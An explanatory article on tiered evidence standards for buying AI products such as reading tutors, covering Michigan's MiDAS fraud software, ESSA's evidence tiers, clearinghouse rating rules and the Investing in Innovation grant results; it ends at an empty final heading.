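# Tiered evidence standards for deploying AI systems in high-stakes institutions

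## What evidence tiers are and why buyers of AI might need them

An evidence tier is a grade for the strength of the evidence behind a claim, based mostly on the design of the supporting study. Claims backed by a randomized experiment rank highest, and claims backed only by a reasoned argument, with no results yet, rank lowest. United States education law has included four such tiers since 2015, and since 2002 the federal government has run a body that reviews education research. There are now proposals to grade claims about artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way.

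The ladder is meant for buyers. When a school district considers an AI reading tutor, or a hospital considers software to flag patients at risk of infection, the vendor says the product works, and often nobody on the buyer's staff can check. Checking the tutor properly would require a group of pupils who do not use it, a reading test that the vendor did not write, most of a school year and someone who knows statistics.

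In *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Burtell and Toner (2024) wrote that good tools for measuring an AI system's reliability, fairness and security were missing both inside and outside the US government. They compared the situation with drinking water. To call water safe, a regulator has to know what could contaminate it, how to detect each contaminant and how much of it is acceptable, and the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of all this. Agencies buying AI had no such list, only general terms such as "safe" and "explainable". Burtell and Toner did not want one universal test for all AI, but they thought it wrong to leave each agency, or each employee, to decide what level of performance was good enough.

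### Michigan's fraud software

Their example of what can go wrong is MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Michigan's unemployment agency began developing it with private contractors in 2011 and opened it to claimants in October 2013. According to a federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the software ran each claim through logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. When it flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return the form or ticking certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. The four people in that lawsuit lost money months or years later, when the state refused new benefits, intercepted tax refunds or garnished wages.

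In August 2017 the agency's parent body published its own count of the system's errors in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases under review, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. That comes to about 34,000, which is probably the origin of Burtell and Toner's "over 34,000 individuals", although the agency was counting cases and one person could have several. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives higher figures of about 40,000 people and a 93 percent error rate, but the percentage comes from a January 2017 newspaper report, published before the agency had finished its review. Human review helped but was not nearly enough, since the agency also reversed 44 percent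 of another 22,589 cases in which an investigator had looked at the computer's work.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but they had not tried to cheat. They were penalized because the agency had labeled their cases as fraud. Bad data contributed to some of the wrong findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of the cases that staff had also handled, and 72 percent of the reversals in that batch involved wages that the agency had averaged from quarterly reports. Averaging can make someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have done both at once.

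The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. By then, as Carr recounts, people had lost homes and cars and gone bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement that a Michigan court approved in January 2024.

MiDAS is an imperfect example because its handwritten rules made it much simpler than the AI systems on sale today, and because agency staff drafted many of its forms themselves, unlike customers who can't see inside the product they buy. But it shows clearly the difference between efficacy claims and safety claims. An efficacy claim is that a system produces a stated benefit for its users or for the people they use it on. A safety claim is that the rate or severity of harm stays below a stated level, for instance that fewer than one fraud finding in a hundred falls on an honest person. Michigan wanted MiDAS to save effort, catch fraud and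 raise revenue. It did raise revenue, as the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review, and an official watching that fund would have thought the system a success.

Checking the safety claim would have taken little work. If trained staff had re-examined 200 of the computer's findings before launch, they would have found roughly 170 mistakes, given an error rate of 85 percent.

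### Why doubtful claims drive out good products

Buyers who cannot check sellers' claims can protect themselves by discounting all of them, but this can drive good products off the market. Akerlof (1970) showed how in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars as his example. The same could happen with AI reading tutors, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a tutor that works is worth $30 per pupil to a school district, and one that does not is worth nothing. If half the tutors on sale work and the district cannot tell which half, it should pay at most $15 per pupil for any of them. A maker that spends $20 per pupil to build and support a working tutor would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. Only the useless tutors remain, and the most the district should pay drops to zero. The district and the maker of a working tutor never do business, even though the district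 would pay $30 and the maker would sell at $20. Akerlof identified guarantees, brand names and professional licences as institutions that can prevent this, and a trustworthy grade for evidence would be another.

His model assumes that the seller knows what the buyer does not, which may not hold for AI. If measurement was as immature as Burtell and Toner thought, many vendors didn't know whether their product worked in a new setting either. Evidence tiers would then also give vendors a reason to find out.

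### Strength of proof and size of harm

"Tier" has another meaning in AI policy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, based on how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on a "high-risk" group, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest mostly alone. The high-risk group includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, and systems that assess what pupils have learned. An AI tutor with ten good trials and one with none fall into the same risk tier if they do the same job. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test and document them, but the "high-risk" label doesn't indicate how well a system did in those tests.

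A buyer can use the two scales together. For example, it might accept a thin argument for software that schedules meeting rooms but require a trial of software used to accuse people of fraud.

### How to find out whether a reading tutor works

Suppose a district has 1,000 third-graders and wants to test an AI reading tutor. Children's reading improves over a year anyway, and the children who readily use the tutor may be the ones who would have improved most without it. Each research design is a way to separate the tutor's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway, and some do this much better than others.

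In a randomised trial, the district draws lots to decide which 500 pupils get the tutor and which 500 carry on as before, and all of them sit the same test in spring. Because chance alone decides who gets the tutor, the two groups should be alike apart from random differences, even in things nobody measured, such as how much parents read at home.

A quasi-experiment compares groups that were not chosen by lottery. The district might compare schools that bought the tutor last year with schools that did not but whose pupils had the same scores the autumn before. This accounts for differences in starting scores, but not for an energetic head teacher who seeks out new software and would have raised scores anyway.

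A correlational study uses only existing records. The district could check whether pupils who spent more minutes on the tutor read better in spring, after adjusting for last year's score and family income. But keen readers may spend more time on the tutor, and adjusting for income won't correct for that.

Whatever the design, the result is a difference between two averages. Researchers convert it to an effect size, which can be compared across tests, by dividing it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If tutored pupils average 103 points, the others average 100 and the SD is 15, the effect size is (103 − 100) / 15 = 0.20 SD. That gain would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

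By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear by luck less than 5 percent of the time when the tutor has no effect. With 500 pupils on each side, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.20 SD about twice in a thousand trials, so the district can reasonably rule out luck. With 50 on each side, it would do so about one time in three, so the same gain would not be significant. With 20,000 on each side, even a gain of 0.03 SD, less than half a point on this test, would be significant.

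### The four tiers in US law

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on schools, uses these designs as evidence tiers. Section 8101(21)(A), printed in U.S. Congress' *United States Statutes at Large, Volume 129, 114th Congress, 1st Session*, defines an "evidence-based" activity as one that meets any of four standards. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section still listed all four in June 2026.

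| ESSA tier | What the activity needs | Enough for section 1003 money? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A significant favourable effect in at least one experimental study | Yes |
| Moderate | The same, in at least one quasi-experimental study | Yes |
| Promising | The same, in at least one correlational study that controls for selection bias | Yes |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Research or a positive evaluation suggesting that it is likely to help, plus "ongoing efforts" to examine its effects | No |

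The study must also be "well-designed and well-implemented" to qualify for any of the top three tiers. According to Education Week (2016), Congress modelled them on an existing federal grant programme, Investing in Innovation, and very few school-improvement models had reached the highest tier at the time.

One study is enough for any of the top three ESSA tiers, and the definition doesn't require failed trials to count against a product. If a vendor runs ten independent trials of a tutor that does nothing, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is about 22 percent. The law also sets no minimum effect size. The tiers grade only claims of efficacy, not harm, so a tutor that raised the average score while setting back a tenth of the pupils could hold the top tier.

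The bottom tier requires no results. *The Evidence Provisions of the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA)* (2016), an explainer, calls it "under evaluation". That label is accurate only if someone is evaluating the product, and the statute neither sets a deadline for the "ongoing efforts" to do so nor says who must make them. The California Department of Education's *Evidence-Based Interventions Under the ESSA* reads the tier as requiring a logic model, which is a diagram or text that sets out how a product's features should lead to its outcomes. It also reads the tier as requiring a state, a district or an outside research organisation to be studying whether the product achieves those outcomes.

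The tier a school needs depends on the source of the money it is spending. The strict rule, which accepts only the top three tiers, covers section 1003 funds. Under the U.S. Code's *School improvement* section, each state sets aside at least 7 percent of its grant under Title I, Part A, the largest federal fund for schools with many poor children, and spends nearly all of that share on schools that need improvement. The top three tiers also earn applicants extra points in seven competitive grant programmes. Elsewhere the bottom tier is enough, and for many optional kinds of spending the requirement applies only if the state has decided that evidence is "reasonably available". In Education Next's *What Works vs. What We Can Evaluate*, Nora Gordon, a professor of public policy at Georgetown University, concludes that the vast majority of ESSA money either requires only the bottom tier or comes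 with no evidence standard. A district that buys an AI tutor with ordinary federal funds needs at most a rationale.

Evidence tiers also have support outside education. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt one shared set of tiers. It also recommends adding an "evidence-building" category to the law on job training, for programmes with a strong rationale but less proof. This category is close to ESSA's bottom tier.

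### What a clearinghouse adds

The legal definition does not specify what makes a study well-designed, or even what counts as an experiment. Suppose the district gives the tutor to every pupil who scores below 40 on a screening test, then compares those just below the cutoff with those just above it. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Education Week used it as an example of a quasi-experiment, which would put the tutor in the moderate tier. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) lists it among experimental studies, which could put the same result in the strong tier.

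A clearinghouse reviews studies against fixed standards, so that all are judged the same way, and publishes ratings of products or programmes. A school administrator can then look up a rating instead of reading the study. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education explains that federal guidance treats an experiment or quasi-experiment as well-designed and well-implemented if it meets the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal clearinghouse.

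A clearinghouse can also gather the studies a vendor would rather not mention, but not all clearinghouses let those studies affect the grade. Evidence for ESSA, a website set up by education researcher Robert Slavin's team, follows the wording of the law, so one good result earns a rating no matter how many other studies found no effect. The Department of Education is stricter with its own competitive grants. For the top two tiers, a single study qualifies only if no significant harmful finding overrides the good one, and the evidence must come from more than one site and at least 350 people. The sample must also overlap with the kind of pupils or schools the applicant plans to serve.

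Gordon worried that these lists favour whatever is easy to test. A trial costs less when the product reaches few pupils and does not change ordinary lessons. Of the 11 elementary maths programmes that Evidence for ESSA rated "strong" when she looked, six were only for pupils who had fallen behind, while all seven of the "promising" ones were for whole classes. A product with no rating may be useless, or nobody may have paid to test it. Gordon feared that officials would miss this, treat a list as complete and refuse to fund anything not on it, even though no clearinghouse could list everything that would meet the bottom tier.

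## How a study earns a rating

Two clearinghouses grade studies for American schools, each by its own rules. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), or WWC, is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, the Department of Education's research arm, and uses the fifth version of its handbook. Evidence for ESSA, from a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, has been running since 2017.

The WWC now works inside a much smaller institute. The department cut 170 of the institute's 192 staff in 2025 and ended 108 of its contracts, then had to rehire some of those staff, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report from GAO, the office that audits for Congress. The WWC has continued its reviews, finishing 271 between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *updated study review protocol and new study reviews available*.

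Suppose the vendor of the AI reading tutor tests it for most of a school year on 1,000 third-graders in ten schools and finds the same three-point gain as before (0.20 SD) on a test with an average of 100. The study's rating depends largely on how pupils got the tutor and which pupils the vendor included in its analysis.

### What federal reviewers check first

The WWC gives a study two ratings. The research rating covers the study's design and how well the researchers carried it out, and has three levels: "Meets WWC Standards Without Reservations", "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations" and "Does Not Meet WWC Standards". The effectiveness rating covers the programme's effect on pupils. For example, a flawless trial of a tutor that didn't help pupils would normally get the top research rating and an effectiveness rating of "uncertain effects".

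Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies can reach the top research rating. So can single-case studies, in which researchers observe a handful of pupils repeatedly before and during a programme. A quasi-experiment can get no higher than "with reservations".

Some studies fail before reviewers assess the design. The WWC rejects the spring test as "overaligned" if the vendor built it from passages in its own tutor, because the tutored pupils have already practised the material. If only one school used the tutor and only one other school was the comparison, nobody can separate the tutor's effect from the school's. Comparing this year's third-graders with last year's has a similar problem, since a new principal or a new state test could explain the change. There is no minimum length, so a three-week study can qualify.

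### Pupils who go missing

Suppose the vendor randomly assigns 500 pupils to each group, and the tutor does nothing. By spring, the comparison group has lost 40 average readers who moved away or missed the test. The tutor group has also lost 40 average readers, plus 60 struggling ones whose parents pulled them out because they disliked the software. If those 60 would have averaged 85 on the test, the remaining 400 pupils average 102.25. The tutor appears to have raised scores by 2.25 points, or 0.15 SD, because some of the group's weakest readers have left.

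Researchers call this loss attrition. Overall attrition is the share of all pupils lost from the study, here 140 of 1,000, or 14 percent. Differential attrition is the difference between the two groups' attrition rates, here 20 percent minus 8 percent, or 12 percentage points.

Reviewers cannot know how the missing pupils would have scored. The WWC therefore uses a statistical model, with assumptions taken from past education trials, to estimate which combinations of overall and differential attrition could bias a result by at least 0.05 SD (three quarters of a point on this test). Reviewers use a cautious set of assumptions for programmes that could affect who stays in the study, such as after-school classes, and an optimistic set for programmes that probably don't, such as extra material used in ordinary lessons. A tutor used in class would normally fall under the optimistic set.

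| Pupils lost overall | Largest acceptable gap between groups, cautious | Largest acceptable gap between groups, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |

At 14 percent overall, the optimistic limit is 10.8 points, so the vendor's trial has high attrition and can be rated no higher than "with reservations". If the tutor group had lost 60 pupils instead of 100, overall attrition would be 10 percent and the gap would be 4 points, which is acceptable under either set of assumptions.

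High attrition doesn't disqualify a trial. Under the optimistic assumptions, the researchers only have to adjust their estimate for the autumn scores of the pupils who remain, while under the cautious ones they must also show that those pupils started out alike.

### Groups that start out different

Every quasi-experiment has to pass that check on starting scores too. The WWC accepts a gap of up to 0.05 SD, or 0.75 points on this test, without statistical adjustment. If the gap is between 0.05 and 0.25 SD (up to 3.75 points), the researchers must adjust for it. If the gap is larger, the study fails for that whole area of reading.

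The upper limit allows a starting gap of 0.25 SD, which is larger than the entire benefit the vendor reports, so the result depends heavily on how the study adjusts for that gap.

The WWC does not check attrition in quasi-experiments. It already assumes that their groups may differ in unobserved ways, and it caps their rating for that reason, no matter how many pupils a study lost.

### From one study to a programme rating

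Effectiveness ratings use the names of the top three ESSA tiers, with "uncertain effects" and "negative effects" below them. The WWC rates each type of outcome separately, so a tutor might get one rating for phonics and another for comprehension. A strong rating requires a positive and statistically significant average effect, based on at least 350 pupils at more than one site (two schools count as two sites). Over half the statistical weight must also come from findings that meet the standards without reservations. A moderate rating usually requires the same number of pupils and sites, but most of the weight can come from findings that meet the standards with reservations. A promising rating is for significant benefits found at a single site or with fewer than 350 pupils.

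For some products the WWC also publishes an intervention report, which combines all the eligible studies that meet its standards. Here a study that found nothing can pull a product down. Suppose the vendor's trial ended with 900 pupils and a gain of 0.20 SD, and a later trial of 2,500 pupils found no gain at all. Each result has a standard error, which measures how far luck is likely to have moved it: about 0.067 SD for the first trial and 0.04 for the second. The WWC weights each result by one divided by its standard error squared, which gives weights of about 225 and 625. The average is then

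(225 × 0.20 + 625 × 0) / 850 = 0.05 SD,

with a standard error of 0.034. To be significant, an average has to be about twice its standard error, and this one is only one and a half times as large. The report would rate the tutor's effects as uncertain.

The vendor might still keep its strong rating. The WWC also rates individual studies, and the first trial would keep its own rating because only a finding of harm in the combined report overrides it. The WWC lists a product under its best rating for any type of outcome, so a tutor with strong evidence on phonics and uncertain effects on comprehension is listed as having strong evidence in at least one area.

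### The Johns Hopkins rules

The current rules are in Version 3 of Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2026), which took effect in June 2026. A strong rating requires a randomised trial with a significant benefit, at least 350 pupils and at least two schools. A moderate rating requires the same from a quasi-experiment. Vendors can combine smaller studies to reach 350 pupils. For a promising rating, two teachers and 30 pupils in each group can be enough.

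Most studies must last at least 10 weeks from the pupils' first use of the product to the final test, or eight weeks for science and family engagement. The comparison pupils must continue their ordinary lessons, so a study comparing the tutor with a rival new product doesn't count. In quasi-experiments and small trials, the two groups' starting scores must differ by less than about 0.25 SD. Trials that randomise at least 350 individual pupils are exempt from this limit.

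For its top two tiers, Johns Hopkins allows differential attrition of up to 15 percentage points and sets no limit on overall attrition. The trial that lost 20 percent of its tutor group and 8 percent of its comparison group could therefore earn a strong rating from Johns Hopkins but no better than a moderate one from the WWC.

Evidence for ESSA also gives no rating for a significant benefit if a significant harmful effect on the same kind of outcome overrides it. The harm can come from another test, grade, site or cohort in the same study, or from a different study of the product. The standards don't specify how large the harm must be to override the benefit. Finding no effect doesn't count as harm, so the tutor would still be rated strong after the 2,500-pupil trial. The website shows the average effect across all eligible studies, which would be about 0.05 SD, but a buyer who looked only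 at the tier would miss it.

The promising tier is easier to reach than it looks. Suppose whole schools choose whether to use the tutor, five with it and five without. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 100 of them tell us less than 100 unrelated pupils would. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, the 1,000 pupils are worth about

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 92

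unrelated ones, and luck could easily produce a gain of 0.20 SD. When a proper analysis of such a study finds nothing significant, Evidence for ESSA runs the numbers again as if the pupils were unrelated. If the benefit is now significant, the product may be rated promising. Evidence for ESSA acknowledges that this overstates significance and tells readers to treat promising ratings as preliminary. With these numbers, a tutor that did nothing would pass the second analysis more than a quarter of the time. The WWC, which corrects for the grouping of pupils in schools, would rate the same result as uncertain.

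### One tutor, five ratings

The table shows the best rating the tutor could get from each clearinghouse under five versions of the vendor's test. It assumes that any test the vendor ran found a significant benefit and met the other requirements.

| What the vendor did | Evidence for ESSA | WWC |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned pupils by lottery | Strong | Strong |
| Matched users with non-users from the full autumn roster | Moderate | Moderate |
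| Matched only pupils who had both autumn and spring scores | Promising | Moderate |
| Counted only pupils above a usage cut-off | Excluded | Moderate |
| Has not tested the tutor yet | No rating | No rating |

In the second version, families at the ten schools decide whether to sign up, and there is no lottery. The vendor starts with every pupil who took the autumn test and matches those who signed up with similar pupils who didn't. The matching uses only information from before the tutor arrived. Anyone who used the tutor at all counts as a user. Reviewers can therefore see how many pupils each group lost by spring.

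In the third version, the vendor waits until summer, takes a file of pupils who have both scores, and matches pupils within it. The file has no record of the 60 struggling readers who used the tutor and then left. If they were already weak readers in autumn, matching on autumn scores would reveal a problem. But if their autumn scores were average and they fell behind during the year, the groups would look well matched and the false gain of 0.15 SD would remain. For this reason, Evidence for ESSA rates such studies no higher than "promising". The WWC can rate them "moderate" because it does not check attrition in quasi-experiments.

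The fourth version is the most misleading. The vendor counts as users only pupils who spent at least 30 minutes a week on the tutor, as some real vendors have done. Suppose again that the tutor does nothing, and that 200 of the 500 pupils given it, the keen readers, reach the cut-off. They average 103 in autumn and 106 in spring, while the comparison group averages 100 both times. Even after the vendor subtracts the three-point head start, the tutor appears to have produced a gain of three points, or 0.20 SD, which is statistically significant with groups of this size.

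Evidence for ESSA does not accept this comparison because it requires the treatment group to include every pupil who used the product, however little. The WWC regards a randomised trial that drops its light users as "compromised" and reviews it as a quasi-experiment. The head start is 0.20 SD, within the WWC's limit of 0.25, so the study could meet the standards with reservations and earn the useless tutor a moderate rating.

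Schools have good reason to ask how the tutor affects pupils who use it, and a randomised trial can estimate this without a cut-off. Suppose the whole tutor group gained 0.08 SD, 40 percent of its pupils used the tutor and nobody in the comparison group did. If the tutor had no effect on pupils who never used it, the entire gain came from that 40 percent, and the average gain among users was 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 SD. The WWC accepts this estimate, which statisticians call a complier average causal effect, but usually rates a programme on the result for the whole group.

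In the fifth version, the vendor has a logic model and a study under way. That can legally qualify the tutor for the bottom tier, but neither clearinghouse will rate the tutor on that basis. The WWC uses the bottom tier only in its guides to teaching practice, for advice based on expert opinion. Evidence for ESSA doesn't use that tier and would list the tutor under "No Studies Met Inclusion Requirements". The tutor with the usage cut-off would get the same label, so a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the vendor had no study or had one that the reviewers rejected. A tutor with an acceptable study that showed no benefit would be listed under "Qualifying Studies Found No Significant Positive Outcomes".

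### What Version 3 changed

The previous rules, Version 2.1 of Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2023), sorted quasi-experiments by when the researchers matched pupils. A study could be rated moderate if they did this before the final test, but no better than promising if they did it afterwards. Version 3 sorts quasi-experiments by which pupils are in the sample. A study of old records can now be rated moderate if it starts from the full autumn roster, while a study planned in advance is capped at promising if it keeps only pupils with complete data.

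Evidence for ESSA changed its rule on the grounds that bias depends more on how researchers select the sample than on when they select it. The third version of the tutor study shows why that is sensible, but the old rule did offer some protection. A vendor that already has the spring scores can try several ways of matching and report the one that makes its product look best. The new rules forbid using information from after the start of the programme to form the groups, but an outsider can't easily check that a vendor with the scores didn't look at them.

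Version 3 is also stricter about who is in each group. The old standard was "similar demographics", with no numerical limit. Quasi-experiments must now report at least three of five characteristics (grade, race or ethnicity, disability, English-learner status and economic disadvantage), and the groups must differ by less than 0.5 SD on each one reported. That is still a wide margin for percentages. Under one accepted formula, half the pupils in the comparison group can be poor when 73 percent are in the group using the product. A quasi-experiment is also disqualified if the vendor gave the product to teachers because of their past results. If either group makes up less than a fifth of the sample, the researchers must explain in detail how that happened.

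New rules apply to studies that use only public data, such as the average scores that states publish for each school. These averages mix pupils who used the tutor with pupils who didn't, and anyone can look them up before deciding which schools to compare. An independent evaluator must do the work, follow selection rules set in advance and explain what they did to avoid searching for a good result, and even then the study can be rated no higher than promising.

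Other changes made ratings easier to get. Version 2.1 required a significant benefit across a band of grades, such as grades 3 to 6. Under Evidence for ESSA's old rules, a gain in first grade alone did not count if kindergarten and second grade showed no gain and the combined result was not significant. A significant benefit in one grade is now enough if the study of that grade meets the tier's other requirements by itself. If a vendor tests a useless tutor in grades 3, 4 and 5 and analyses each grade separately, the chance of a significant benefit in at least one grade is about 7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a single combined test. A significant harmful result in another grade could still cancel the rating.

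The minimum length fell from 12 weeks to 10 for most subjects. Version 2.1 rejected trials and matched studies with differential attrition above 15 points, but these now appear to be eligible for a promising rating. Preschool programmes tested only at the end of preschool can now be rated strong, whereas previously the highest rating they could get was promising.

Evidence for ESSA used to reject tests written by the product's developer. It now allows them if the study shows that the test is reliable and does not favour the product's users, and explains why no independent test would do. The vendor of a reading tutor would struggle to meet the last condition because there are many independent reading tests. It would be easier for the vendor of a product that teaches something standard tests don't cover, such as how to question a chatbot's answers.

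Evidence for ESSA plans to review its older listings again under the new rules and warns that some may still reflect earlier standards. Until it finishes, two tutors with the same tier may have met different requirements.

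## Whether higher tiers predicted later success

The closest thing to a field test of evidence tiers is Investing in Innovation (i3), the federal grant programme on which Congress modelled the ESSA tiers. Between 2010 and 2016, it gave 172 grants worth $1.4 billion to school districts, universities and non-profit organisations. Ideas with stronger prior evidence could get larger grants, and every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation. The results therefore show whether ideas with stronger prior evidence did better in new tests.

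Development grants, the lowest tier, went to new ideas not yet shown to help pupils. Validation grants required moderate evidence and scale-up grants strong evidence. The U.S. Department of Education (2016) told scale-up applicants to cite up to four earlier studies, which it would check against WWC standards. Development grants were worth $2 million to $5 million and validation grants up to $30 million, according to Sparks (2018), in *Investing in Innovation ‘Gems’ Show Tricky Path for Districts Using Evidence*. KIPP, a network of charter schools, won a scale-up grant of $50 million over five years, according to Results for America's *Federal Impact Snapshot* (2020).

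Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, which covers the 148 grants with findings available by August 2021. They counted an idea as a success if its evaluation found at least one significant benefit for pupils and no significant harm, after a correction for testing several outcomes.

| Grant type | Prior evidence required | Grants evaluated | Successes | Share |
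|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Strong | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Validation | Moderate | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| Development | None | 99 | 15 | 15% |
| All | | 148 | 39 | 26% |

The tiers had ranked in the same order in an interim count. *The Investing in Innovation Fund* (Boulay, Goodson and colleagues, 2018) reported 12 successes among the first 67 evaluations. According to Sparks, half of the scale-up grants, 33 percent of the validation grants and 8 percent of the development grants had succeeded at that point.

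### How much of the gap came from the evidence

Nine scale-up grants are too few to show whether strong evidence predicts success better than moderate evidence does. If one more had failed, their success rate would have fallen from 56 to 44 percent, below the rate for validation grants. Pooling the two upper tiers makes more sense. Together they had 24 successes in 49 grants, or 49 percent, compared with 15 percent for development grants.

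Some of that gap reflects bad studies of ideas that may have been fine. The table lists an idea as unsuccessful if its evaluation failed WWC standards, and nearly all of the 36 evaluations that failed belonged to development grants. Goodson and colleagues report that over two-thirds of the 99 development evaluations met the standards, which means at least 67, and that 111 evaluations of all kinds had acceptable findings on pupils, which leaves about 44 for the upper tiers. Among these sound evaluations, the success rates are roughly 24 in 44, or 55 percent, for the upper tiers and 15 in 67, or 22 percent, for development grants. This reduces the upper tiers' advantage from more than three times the development grants' success rate to about two and a half times. Luck alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand times.

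But besides stronger prior evidence, the upper-tier winners also had the most experience and the most money, as Education Week noted in 2013. Thirty-six development grantees failed to deliver their programme as planned, many of them while running it in several places for the first time. An organisation that has already run a successful trial is probably better at running programmes in schools, however good or bad its idea is.

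The size of the studies may matter even more. Suppose every idea in i3 had the same true effect, 0.10 SD. A small development study with a standard error of 0.10 SD would find a significant benefit 17 percent of the time. If a larger grant paid for a study with a standard error of 0.05 SD, that study would find one 52 percent of the time. These figures are close to the real ones, even though every idea in the example is equally effective.

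Some i3 studies were too small. Twelve estimates larger than 0.20 SD in either direction, four of them pointing to harm, were not statistically significant. In The Hechinger Report's *Only a quarter of federally funded education innovations benefited students*, Barbara Goodson, who led the final report, said the department had learned that it needed more pupils to get significant results and had increased sample sizes even for early-stage ideas. Many of the development grants that "found no benefit" may have had studies too small to detect one.

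The definition of success was also generous, since a benefit in one subject was enough even if the grantee had hoped to improve three. Of the 112 evaluations that met WWC standards, 75 did so only "with reservations", the lower of the two passing grades. About two-thirds of the scale-up grantees left a fairly large number of schools, teachers or pupils out of their evaluations, often without explaining why. If the programme was working less well for those left out, the published results made it look more effective than it was.

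In other ways the i3 evaluations were better than most education research. For 139 of the 148 grants, neither the grantee nor the developer collected or analysed the outcome data. All but one evaluator registered the study design in advance, which made it harder to hide a bad result or search for a better one. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluation of Investing in Innovation* reports that the research firm Abt Associates both advised the evaluators and judged their work, but used separate teams.

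A few ideas moved up the grant tiers as the designers of the tiers had hoped. Building Assets, Reducing Risks, a system that alerts staff when a pupil starts to struggle, did well with a development grant and then with a larger grant in other parts of the country. It won a third grant in 2017 to expand nationally, and The Hechinger Report found it in more than 300 schools.

Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for first-graders that costs about $10,000 per pupil, is a harder case. An i3-era randomised trial found a very large gain at the end of first grade, but a follow-up study reported that by fourth grade the tutored pupils were reading far worse than similar untutored pupils. Henry May, who worked on both studies, suspected that the first-grade test was full of short words the children had memorised during tutoring. Reading Recovery disputes the follow-up because three-quarters of the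 pupils had dropped out of the study by then, which is a serious objection. But the i3 trial covered only first grade, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

### Why one good result often fails to repeat

Suppose the vendor of the AI reading tutor runs a trial with 350 pupils, the minimum for a strong rating, and assigns each pupil by lottery. With 175 in each group, the standard error of the effect size is

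√(1/175 + 1/175) = 0.107 SD.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant effect when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which requires a true effect 2.80 times the standard error. That multiple is the sum of 1.96, to reach the significance threshold, and 0.84, so that chance puts the estimate below the threshold only one time in five. Here the required effect is 2.80 × 0.107 = 0.30 SD. If the vendor has autumn scores that explain half the variation in spring scores, the standard error drops to 0.076 and the trial can detect 0.21 SD with the same power. Trials that assign whole schools need many more pupils to reach that power.

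Most education programmes have much smaller effects than that. The best evidence comes from *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019), which collected 141 randomised trials with more than 1.2 million pupils. The NCEE, a US federal evaluation centre, and the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, commissioned the trials. Both publish every trial whatever it finds, so the data include the failures.

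The average effect was 0.06 SD, or about one point on the reading test used in the earlier examples, and 0.04 SD when more precise trials were given more weight. A significant benefit was found in 23 percent of the trials and significant harm in 3 percent. The median trial had 2,386 pupils, yet the average trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.21 SD or more. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40 percent of the trials uninformative because their results were about as consistent with a useless programme as with a useful one.

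Suppose that the tutor's true effect is 0.06 SD. In the 350-pupil trial with autumn scores, an estimate has to reach 0.148 SD to be significant, which is about two and a half times the true effect. That would happen about 12 percent of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 0.19 SD, roughly three times the true effect. A vendor with such a result would have run an honest trial and earned a strong rating, but if it repeated the trial, it would again have only about a 12 percent chance of a significant result. It would need about 4,400 pupils to raise that chance to 80 percent.

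A tutor that did nothing would pass the 350-pupil trial 2.5 percent of the time. The slightly useful tutor is about five times as likely to pass, so passing is decent evidence that a tutor helps, but far from proof.

*Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) estimates the size of this exaggeration using 22 EEF trials with promising results. For each trial, the researchers assumed a true effect based on outside evidence, simulated many repeats of the trial and kept only the repeats that looked promising. The estimates they kept averaged 1.5 times the assumed effect when it was based on studies of similar programmes, which existed for only eight of the trials. They averaged 3.1 times the assumed effect when it was based on typical effects for the same subject and grade, and 5.6 times when it was based on the NCEE's averages.

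The range is wide because it depends on the true effect, which is unknown. The highest figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that programmes with promising results are no better than average. Still, if the figure is 1.5, a buyer who reads of a 0.20 SD gain should expect about 0.13 SD.

### What happened in second trials

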